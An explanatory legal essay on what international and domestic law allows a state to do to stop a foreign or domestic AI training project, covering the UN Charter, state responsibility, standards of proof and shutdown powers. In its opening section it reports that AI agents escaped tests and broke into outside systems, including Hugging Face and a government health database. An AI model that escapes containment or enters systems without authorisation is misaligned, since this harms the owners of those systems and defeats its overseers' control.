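# How far a state may go to stop an unsanctioned AI development project: law, military limits and duties afterwards

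## What the question is and where the law stands

Governments routinely close unsafe factories, raid illicit laboratories and prosecute the people in charge inside their own borders, and the same powers can cover a project to develop artificial intelligence (AI). If the project is in another country, a government that wants to end it by force is subject to the rules that restrain states from attacking one another, which contain no special provision for AI. No state has publicly used armed force to stop an AI project, so lawyers have to reason from general international law and from strikes and invasions that governments carried out for other reasons.

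### What a large AI project consists of

A large AI project consists of an industrial facility, people and files. The facility is a data centre, a building or group of buildings with thousands of specialised chips, the cables that join them, a cooling plant and an electricity supply measured in megawatts. Researchers write the code, prepare the data and start a training run, the computation that repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to improve its output. They measure the run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The final parameters are called the model weights.

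An inspector can find a data centre, a utility can cut its power and an aircraft can destroy it. A model's weights are harder to control, because anyone who holds them can copy them to another continent, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. The staff also keep what they know. Action against the site therefore achieves most before or during training. Afterwards, the model that worries the other government may be elsewhere.

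### Why one project might concern everyone

Some AI scientists and company heads believe that a single AI project could endanger people everywhere. They expect developers to keep building more capable systems, perhaps up to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they doubt that anyone can reliably control such a system. If one developer lost control of its system, or a malicious user obtained it, the damage would spread beyond the site however careful other developers had been, because a model can act over the internet and its weights can be copied elsewhere.

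Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the main threats from AI, and said that no country could contain them alone. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the same meeting that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly.

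The question became practical in July 2026, when nearly 700 AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) escaped an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* and Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). OpenAI also confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at the software repository RubyGems. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached outside systems during tests, and Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health database.

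These events are good evidence that agents can break into real systems against their developers' instructions, but much weaker evidence that one project could threaten everybody. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council that his company had used AI to defend itself, and dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) quotes him as opposing "fear-based narratives". He thought unequal access to powerful AI was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. A former chief of staff of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, objected in IPS Journal in October that talk of existential risk had drawn attention away from harms already under way, such as algorithmic discrimination and the effects of AI on work.

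US President Donald Trump's objection was different. At the General Assembly on 22 September, he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI and promised to encourage the technology, though he added that the United States would be careful and would watch it closely through the Department of Justice, Arab News reported. A state can fully accept that AI is dangerous and still reject international control because it denies that any outsider has the authority to decide what happens on its soil.

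### Where the project is and who runs it

A state has ordinary authority over a project on its own territory. The legislature can require a licence, a regulator can order a halt, and police can carry out a warrant, all within the limits of the constitution and human rights law. The international rules on force between states do not apply to a police raid, because only one state takes part.

A private project abroad is a harder case. State A's police have no powers in State B, and an airstrike on a company's premises there is force against State B, even if State B's government has never heard of the project. State A can, however, ask for help from that government, which can inspect, regulate or close the company. Much of the legal argument depends on whether State B is willing and able to do so.

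If the project is another state's own programme, the government that State A would otherwise ask for help is running it. State A would be demanding that a foreign state give up its own policy, and an attack would hit state property and perhaps the armed forces. Responsibility is easier to settle, since the acts of a state's organs are the acts of the state, but the risk of war is greater.

### The law before, during and after the use of force

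International lawyers divide the rules on an armed operation into three bodies. The law on the use of force (*jus ad bellum*) governs whether a state may resort to force. The law of armed conflict (or international humanitarian law) governs how the fighting may proceed, including which people and objects soldiers may attack and how much harm to civilians they may risk. The rules on the aftermath are more scattered, and cover a foreign army's duties towards a population under its control and the duty of a state that broke the law to make good the damage.

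A state has to satisfy each body of law separately. A state with a sound claim of self-defence still commits a war crime if it deliberately bombs the apartment block where the project's engineers live with their families. And a night-time strike that wrecks only chips and hurts nobody may be an unlawful use of force.

Four articles of the UN Charter supply the framework for the resort to force:

- Article 2(4) forbids UN members to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes.
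- Article 39 makes it the Security Council's task to determine whether a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists, and to recommend or decide what to do about it.
- Article 42 allows the Council to take military action when it considers that measures short of force would be inadequate or have proved so.
- Article 51 preserves the right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs against a UN member, until the Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace.

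A state that bombs a data centre abroad without the local government's consent needs either a Security Council decision or a case of self-defence. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a Council decision, and two of them, the United States and China, lead the world in AI. The Council therefore cannot authorise force against a project in either country unless that country lets the resolution pass.

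### What "unsanctioned" can mean

No treaty bans frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) or sets up a body to license it, so "unsanctioned" can describe quite different legal positions. A company may be defying a statute or court order of the country where it works. That country can decide whether to punish the company, but no other state has a legal claim. If states concluded a treaty, or the Security Council passed a binding resolution, a government that ran or sheltered a forbidden project would breach a duty to other states, and they could hold it to account.

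In its weakest sense, "unsanctioned" means only that no competent authority has approved the project. Most countries in 2026 have no authority with the power to approve a frontier model, so the word does not imply wrongdoing there. International law does not presume such a project illegal either. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. State B may therefore allow what no rule forbids, subject to its general duty not to let its territory become a source of harm to others. When State A calls a project in State B unsanctioned, it may mean only that it disapproves of the project.

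Several people want the law to give "unsanctioned" more meaning. Stanciuc reported that Bengio asked the Council for a licensing system for frontier AI. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) called for an outright ban. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, urged their own profession to work on international regulation without delay. Others support the use of force. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, has drafted a treaty that provides for attacks on forbidden projects. Some strategists expect rivals to deter one another by sabotage.

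### Where governments stood in late 2026

The Security Council had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, but its briefing on 23 September 2026 was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France, which chaired the meeting, argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it spreads expertise useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against any drift "toward global governance". Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, and that the British foreign secretary said governments could not leave public protection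 to technology companies.

France's argument is of some legal interest because the Council's power to act depends on a link to international peace. But a briefing is only for hearing speakers, and agreeing that a subject belongs on the agenda falls far short of finding under Article 39 that a particular project threatens the peace. The American position makes such a finding unlikely for now.

Two days before the briefing, Finland and Norway had published an appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a system crosses a capability threshold. Some commentators took this for a demand for an international agency, which overstates the wording. The appeal also asks companies for mandatory testing before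 release and for independent evaluation. The initial signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

The appeal is not binding and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out, and the first signatories did not include the United States, China, Britain or France. Even if states built the institution exactly as the appeal describes, it could check a project and call a meeting but would have no power to shut anything down.

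The United States and China took a narrower path. After a summit in Washington in late September, they announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other of incidents. ChinaTechNews.com Staff's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' announcements, which differ mainly in name. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, and Beijing calls them an AI dialogue. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as another term for AI, so the name does not mean the two governments have agreed on anything about superintelligence in the stricter sense.

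The trigger for a warning is still undecided. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger was an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission, and that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. State A could use the channel to ask about an accident in State B, but the announcements do not oblige either side to stop a project because the other fears it.

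By 11 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was saying that the dialogue had been established but the channel was still being prepared, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump said that both leaders wanted regulations, according to a Fox News account relayed in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The tone was warmer than in September, but the military understanding covers the use of AI in war, not its development. In the same week Washington tightened its limits on Chinese companies'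 remote access to advanced chips.

At the start of the week of 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of a race to the bottom on safety standards at an AI safety summit that the UN held with Barbados, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). The next day he asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods of verifying risks, and a multilateral framework under independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he wants states to develop the framework within a year. Until they do, a government that wants to stop a foreign project has no international licensing rule to invoke against it.

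### The example case

An imaginary case helps to test the rules. A private company in State B is training a model on 10,000 H100-equivalent chips, and State A wants to stop the training. The H100 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022, and "equivalent" means the company may use other chips with the same total computing power. In the starting version of the case, no treaty on AI binds either state, and State B has not ordered the company to stop.

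One H100 can do about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second in the number format common in training, so 10,000 of them can do about 10¹⁹. Real training runs waste much of that capacity, but at 40 per cent efficiency, 100 days of training would still come to roughly 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the 10²⁵ threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The chips alone would draw about 7 megawatts at full load, and the whole site perhaps twice that. The site would be a large industrial customer for the local grid, but a company little known outside the industry could easily afford it.

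State A might work out most of these figures from chip sales and electricity use. But it could not learn from them what the company is training the model to do, how capable the result will be, or whether State B's government is involved.

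## Establishing what the project is, who answers for it and how good the evidence is

Before State A's lawyers can say what it may do about the company in State B, its officials must find out what the company is building, who can order it to stop, whether State B is legally responsible, and how sure they are of each answer. An early error affects every later step. If officials mistake a commercial project for a military one, for example, they will threaten the wrong party and cite the wrong rule.

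### What outsiders can see

Hardware is the easiest part of an AI project to find. Satellites can detect the building, its grid connection and the heat from its cooling equipment, and the few firms that make AI chips keep sales records. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that governments combine this evidence with open sources, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. They work at MIRI and want a ban, so they have reason to argue that states could verify one. But this part of their case is modest, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are hard to hide.

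MIRI published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the treaty's commentary, intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centres are. MIRI is less confident about work inside military facilities, and about a few researchers who develop a new method on ordinary computers.

State A may locate the chips without knowing what they are used for. The same hardware can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one, and electricity use is a poor guide to which it is doing. To tell reliably, inspectors need access to the chips or the software, which requires cooperation from the company or State B. State A also cannot see the algorithms or the staff's intentions from outside. Satellites cannot detect the copying of a model's weights, so State A could watch the building every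 day and still not know that a copy had been taken elsewhere.

Spies and informants could fill some of these gaps, but perhaps not the most important one, which is how capable the project's next model will be. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique of a plan for states to deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage, points out that developers themselves cannot reliably predict this, even for a narrow task such as finding software flaws. Later training and added tools can also improve a finished model in ways they did not foresee. A stolen memo would therefore give State A the developers' guess, which it would have to interpret from outside the project.

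MIRI also found that the plan is circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat but would have to make the threat to get the inspections. The essay proposes drawing the line much earlier, at things outsiders can count, such as a concentration of chips. State A would then have better evidence, but of a less important fact, because the existence of a large data centre does not prove that there is a dangerous model.

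### How quickly 10,000 chips pass a limit

The draft treaty uses computation as its measure. It rates one H100 at 990 × 10¹² FLOP a second, so at the same 40 per cent efficiency as before the whole site does

10,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second.

Dividing an amount of computation by this rate gives the time the site needs to perform it. The table shows this time for three thresholds in the draft and for the training of GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023, which the research group Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The last column shows how long the same computations would take on 16 chips, the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored.

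| Computation | 10,000 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (states must report runs between this and 10²⁴ in advance) | 42 minutes | 18 days |
| 10²³ FLOP (limit for further training of an existing model) | 7 hours | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (limit for any training run) | 2.9 days | 5 years |
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (estimate for GPT-4) | 58 days | 100 years |

The drafters estimate that 10²² FLOP would take about a week on 16 chips, assuming the chips run at full capacity. The efficiency is a guess in both their estimate and the table, and halving it would double every time in the table.

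The draft treaty gives a government accused of a breach 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself. The example site would do about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in 36 hours, half the limit for a training run, and 1.7 × 10²⁴ in five days. If State A was not satisfied with the explanation, it could ask for an inspection. The treaty's executive council would have to approve the request by majority vote, and State B would then have another 24 hours to open the site. A run that began on the day of the complaint would be well over the limit before an inspector arrived. The drafters concede that five days may be too long.

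The duty to declare hardware protects them better. Under the draft, State B would have to register any cluster above 16 chips, so an undeclared hall with 10,000 chips would be a breach even if nobody had switched it on. State B has no such duty in the example case, because no treaty binds it.

Exceeding the limit is also weak evidence that a project is close to superintelligence. Yet under the draft, anyone who exceeds it without authorisation "shall be assumed" to be aiming for superintelligence. The accuser therefore doesn't have to prove intent, but the assumption is not evidence that the developer has that intent, let alone the ability to carry it out. The commentary in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies puts the limit below the level at which the drafters expect danger from current algorithms, and counts between 50 and 100 models that had passed it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues give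 two examples, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. GPT-4 used about 20 times the limit.

Scher and colleagues defend a low limit by arguing that nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, and that better algorithms make a model of any given size more capable each year. This is a fair argument for a licensing threshold, where an error delays a product, but a much weaker one for an attack. Dozens of models that caused no catastrophe would also have exceeded the limit.

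### When a company's project is its state's act

Control of an AI project can be split among companies in several countries. The company may rent its chips from the owner of the data centre, belong to a parent in a third country and store its weights with a cloud provider in a fourth. State A needs to know which of them can halt the run, or it will lose days making a demand of someone who cannot comply.

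Whether State B is responsible for the run is a separate question, governed mainly by the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, adopted in 2001. A state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of private people and companies is generally not attributable to the state where they live or work. For example, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was not an act of the United States merely because OpenAI is an American company.

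Under Article 4, an act by any state organ, from a ministry or the armed forces down to a local council, is an act of the state if the organ was acting in its official capacity. If State B's defence ministry trains the model in its own laboratory, State B is training the model. Under Article 7, the training remains State B's act even if the laboratory ignores the minister's order to stop.

Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only while they exercise it. The Commission's commentary gives the example of a railway company with police powers. The state is responsible for the company's policing but not for its ticket sales. If State B had hired the AI company to inspect chip imports, it would be responsible for those inspections but not for the company's training of a model to sell.

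Private conduct can also become the state's under Article 8, if the people concerned act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) interpreted control narrowly in the *Nicaragua* case of 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, but the Court refused to attribute their abuses to the United States without proof that it had effective control of the operations involved. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of "overall control", in a case about whether the war in Bosnia counted as international. The ICJ kept to its stricter test in 2007.

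Grants, cheap electricity and an official on the board would not make the training run State B's act. Full state ownership alone would not either, because international law generally treats a company as separate from its owner. A ministry's order to train this model for the ministry's use would be enough, if State A could prove it.

A state can become responsible for conduct after the fact under Article 11 if it acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. When militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the ICJ held Iran responsible for the initial seizure only because it had failed to protect the embassy. The Court treated the continuing occupation as Iran's own act once Ayatollah Khomeini had endorsed the seizure and Iranian authorities had decided to prolong it. Approval alone is not adoption, so a minister who praises the company at a conference does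 not make its conduct the state's own. A government that declares the run a national project and keeps it going despite foreign protests may well have adopted it.

Attribution does not show that anybody has broken the law. Even if State B's army trained the model openly, State A would still have to identify an obligation that State B had breached, and without a treaty no rule forbids the training itself.

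### State B's duty to control its territory

A state can also be responsible for failing to act. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. The Court based this partly on every state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

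On this basis State B would be responsible for its own omission, not for the company's conduct. The standard is due diligence, which requires proper effort but not a particular result. State B could not simply declare its own effort sufficient. A commentary from Columbia Law School on recent advisory opinions by the ICJ and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea explains that both courts assess diligence objectively, considering the available science and technology, international rules and standards, and the risk of harm. Those opinions concerned climate change, so lawyers can extend them to AI only by analogy. Governments still disagree about whether a general duty of due diligence exists even for cyber operations.

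State A's most useful step would be to send State B a detailed written notice. Once State B has the chip records and the reasons for concern, it can hardly claim ignorance and must make some inquiry. How much more it must do is less certain. If its inspectors examined the run competently and judged it safe, State B would probably have met its duty, even if State A disagreed. If State B refused to look, State A would have a serious complaint, provided it could show a real risk of grave harm across the border. Refusal alone would not permit force. Force requires an armed attack and, when used against a private group, usually also relies on the disputed claim that the host state is "unwilling or unable" to stop the group.

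### How much proof, and what happens if State A is wrong

International courts have no single standard of proof, but the ICJ asks for stronger evidence for graver charges. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain could hardly collect direct proof on territory that Albania controlled, so the court let it rely on inferences from circumstantial facts, as long as they left no room for reasonable doubt. State A would be in much the same position, relying on its purchase records and power readings.

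The judgment also limits how a state may gather its proof. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's consent, partly to secure the mines as evidence. The Court held that this violated Albanian sovereignty. State A likewise could not expect to justify a commando raid on the data centre by pointing to the server logs it recovered.

The ICJ applied a demanding standard of proof to a claim of self-defence in the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003. American forces had destroyed Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit a tanker and a mine damaged a warship. The Court required the United States to prove that Iran was behind the missile and mine attacks. It found the evidence about the mine insufficient because it was "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

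MIRI's draft treaty would require much less evidence. A party could take protective action, which may include military strikes, on "credible evidence" of work aimed at superintelligence. The draft presumes that aim when a training run is unauthorised and over the limit, so credible evidence of the run's size would be nearly enough, although the action would still have to be necessary and proportionate. The executive council would review the case, but possibly only after a strike.

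Lawyers disagree about how to judge a state that defends itself against an attack that was never coming. Article 51 of the UN Charter applies "if an armed attack occurs", and on a strict reading the state has broken the Charter however careful it was. State practice offers some support for a milder rule. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The United States suggested that a mistake of fact might not make it legally responsible, and several other governments seemed to agree. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic has tentatively proposed a narrow version of this rule, under which an honest and objectively reasonable mistake might excuse an on-the-spot reaction made with no time to deliberate. Supporters of such a rule judge the decision by what the state knew at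 the time.

The cruiser's crew had minutes to decide, but a government planning a strike on a data centre has days or weeks to question State B, ask for a visit and have independent specialists challenge its analysis. A mistake it could have caught in that time is hard to call reasonable. The excuse would also cover only mistakes of fact. If State A counted the chips correctly but wrongly believed that dangerous training was itself an armed attack, its mistake would be one of law, and an honest belief would not excuse it.

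### The Iraqi weapons claims

In 2002 and early 2003 the American and British governments said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They based their legal case for invading mainly on earlier Security Council resolutions, but that case depended on the claim that Iraq had not disarmed. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, carried out hundreds of inspections and found no stockpiles. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Council that documents about an alleged uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic. Hans Blix, who led the inspections for chemical and biological weapons, said he needed months to finish. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

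The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, then searched the occupied country for the weapons. It reported in autumn 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, destroyed its chemical stockpile that year and given up its biological weapons programme by the mid-1990s. It found only some old chemical munitions. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to resume weapons work once sanctions ended, and had let Iran believe that he might still have such weapons. The invading governments had been wrong about what he possessed, though partly right about his intentions.

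State A's analysts could take several warning signs from this record:

- The case leans on an informant whom they cannot question themselves. The claim about mobile biological laboratories came largely from "Curveball", an Iraqi defector in German hands who later admitted that he had lied. An engineer with a grudge against the company could mislead State A in the same way.
- They read an ambiguous purchase in only one way. The CIA thought Iraq's aluminium tubes were for uranium centrifuges, while specialists at the US Department of Energy thought, correctly, that they suited rockets. Ten thousand chips would suit a customer service chatbot as well as a secret weapons programme.
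- Doubts disappear on the way to the top. The American intelligence estimate of October 2002 recorded dissents that leaders' speeches left out, and Britain's Chilcot inquiry found in 2016 that the government had presented its judgements "with a certainty that was not justified".
- They treat missing evidence as proof of concealment. Iraq had deceived inspectors in the 1990s, so the suspicion was understandable, but it left Iraq with almost no way to prove its innocence. AI companies hide their methods from competitors as a matter of routine.
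- Inspectors on the spot contradict the file, and the government will not wait for them to finish.

An error about an AI project could be harder to discover. The Survey Group looked for objects that would still have been there if they had existed. A strike on a data centre might destroy the half-trained model, and nobody could then find out what it would have become.

Scher and colleagues would reply that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that a government which waits for proof may wait too long. That is a good reason to demand inspections early, on incomplete evidence, because State A can withdraw a mistaken demand. But the 10 per cent is an estimate of the risk from future AI in general. State A would need to know the chance that this company's run would cause the catastrophe, and its only evidence so far is a site that would take two months to match the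 computation used to train a model from 2023.

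## Stopping a project without armed force, at home and abroad

State A's evidence about the company in State B is strong enough to justify questions and measures that State A can reverse if it turns out to be wrong. Most of those measures are available at home, where a government can order a halt, let the company object in court and allow the chips to run again a week later. Abroad, it controls only its own sales, agreements and spending.

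### Police powers at home

If the 10,000 chips were on State A's own territory, its officials would first have to name a law that the company was breaking. In a country that requires no approval for training, police cannot raid the company just because ministers are alarmed, but they may have other grounds, such as if the company smuggled the chips, built the site without a permit or let its model break into someone else's computers. Italy's data protection authority took a similarly indirect route in March 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. OpenAI then closed ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks.

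With a warrant or a court order, officers can cut the power, seal the building, remove the servers and arrest anyone who resists. Human rights law allows them to kill only to protect life, and the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, which a UN congress adopted in 1990, allow intentional lethal force only when it is strictly unavoidable for that purpose. Officers may therefore physically remove an engineer who refuses to leave, but may not shoot her just to stop a training run.

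Even if commanders were convinced that the finished model would kill millions, and that shooting the engineer would therefore protect life, they would need good grounds to believe that people would die almost at once unless officers shot her. It is hard to see how they could have such grounds when the model is only half trained. The European Court of Human Rights dealt with a similar argument about protecting life in *McCann* (1995). British soldiers had shot dead three members of the IRA in Gibraltar in 1988, because their superiors had told them that the three could set off a car bomb by remote control. None of the three had a weapon or a detonator, and the car they had parked held no bomb. The Court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed what they had been told. It still held, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, partly because the planners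 had not allowed for the chance that their intelligence was wrong. A training run is also a much more complex danger than a bomb.

### The European Union's power over models on its market

The European Union has the clearest standing power to take a model away from its users. Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to enforce the AI Act's special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under *Article 93* (European Commission), it may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

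The European Commission's guidance says the rules cover anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies in third countries. If the company in State B wanted European customers, the EU could therefore keep its model from them without State B's help. On 11 September, when asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned, without announcing an order, that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents before.

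The power is much less useful against a training run. The Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a company that trained a model in Europe only for its own use might fall outside the Commission's powers while doing exactly what State A fears. The fine might not deter it either. Ten thousand H100s cost perhaps €250 million, and the maximum fine for a young company with little turnover would be about 6 per cent of that. A member state that wanted to stop the run would have to rely on its own criminal, planning or security law.

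### The American order of June 2026

The United States has no comparable statute, but in 2026 its government came closer than any other to ordering a model switched off. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including its own foreign staff in the United States. According to Anthropic, researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

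Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners of Mythos 5 from the licence requirement. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the requirement, the department withdrew it entirely. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the withdrawal letter. Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

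According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on two legal grounds. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when goods or technology might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

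Mayer Brown's lawyers found the use of both grounds novel. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to bring remote access under export control. The order also covered every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have it struck down. Letters that impose a licence requirement on a single company are fairly routine in the chip trade with China, but this one's breadth was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

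Export law governs transfers, so it is poorly suited to stopping a project. Anthropic could have kept training both models with American staff, and such an order would hardly have affected a company with no foreign users or employees. In The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), the policy researcher Helen Toner objected that the order also cut off allied governments when they should have been using the models for cyber defence. According to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*, Anthropic said that the government should have "the ability to block unsafe deployments" under a fair and transparent statutory process, but that the order had not followed such a process. There is no public record of any government ordering a halt to a training run in 2026.

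### What else an American president could try

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president freeze assets and block transactions after declaring an emergency. But the threat must come at least in substantial part from abroad, and a foreign party must have an interest in the property. The president could use the Act against a project financed by a foreign government, but not against a wholly American one.

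The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones and allocate scarce materials. President Joe Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report very large training runs, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A president might claim all the company's computing capacity for defence work, leaving it nothing to train on. But Congress wrote the Act to get things produced, and a court could well regard the defence work as a pretext for stopping the project.

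If the president simply sent officers to take over the data centre, the company's lawyers would cite *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power.

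Courts have since relied mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. In his view the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he defies Congress's will. Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes in 1947, so Truman was defying its will. Seizing a data centre in 2026 would probably fall in the uncertain middle category, because Congress has neither granted nor refused a general power to shut down AI projects. A court might give the president some leeway in a real emergency, but he would have less if Congress had recently voted down such a power.

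A government may have to pay for property even when it seizes it lawfully. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, so a government that ran its own work on the company's chips would owe their value. It would probably owe nothing if it banned a dangerous use but left the chips with their owner, who could still rent them out. Destroying the chips is harder to classify. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court denied compensation to oil companies whose Manila terminals the US Army had blown up in 1941 to keep them from the advancing Japanese. The AI company would argue that its case is different because no enemy army was approaching its data centre. Under European human rights law, a state must also normally pay an amount reasonably related to the value of what it takes.

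### Proposals for a shutdown power

Several American politicians want a statute instead of this improvisation. In July two members of the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Roll Call reported that a company that refused could be fined up to $20 million a day. Over the 58 days the example site would need to match GPT-4's training, the maximum penalty would be almost $1.2 billion, several times the cost of the chips. Senate negotiators were meanwhile working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

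Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The example site would perform that many operations in about 29 days. The department could also order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet or disabled, and some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

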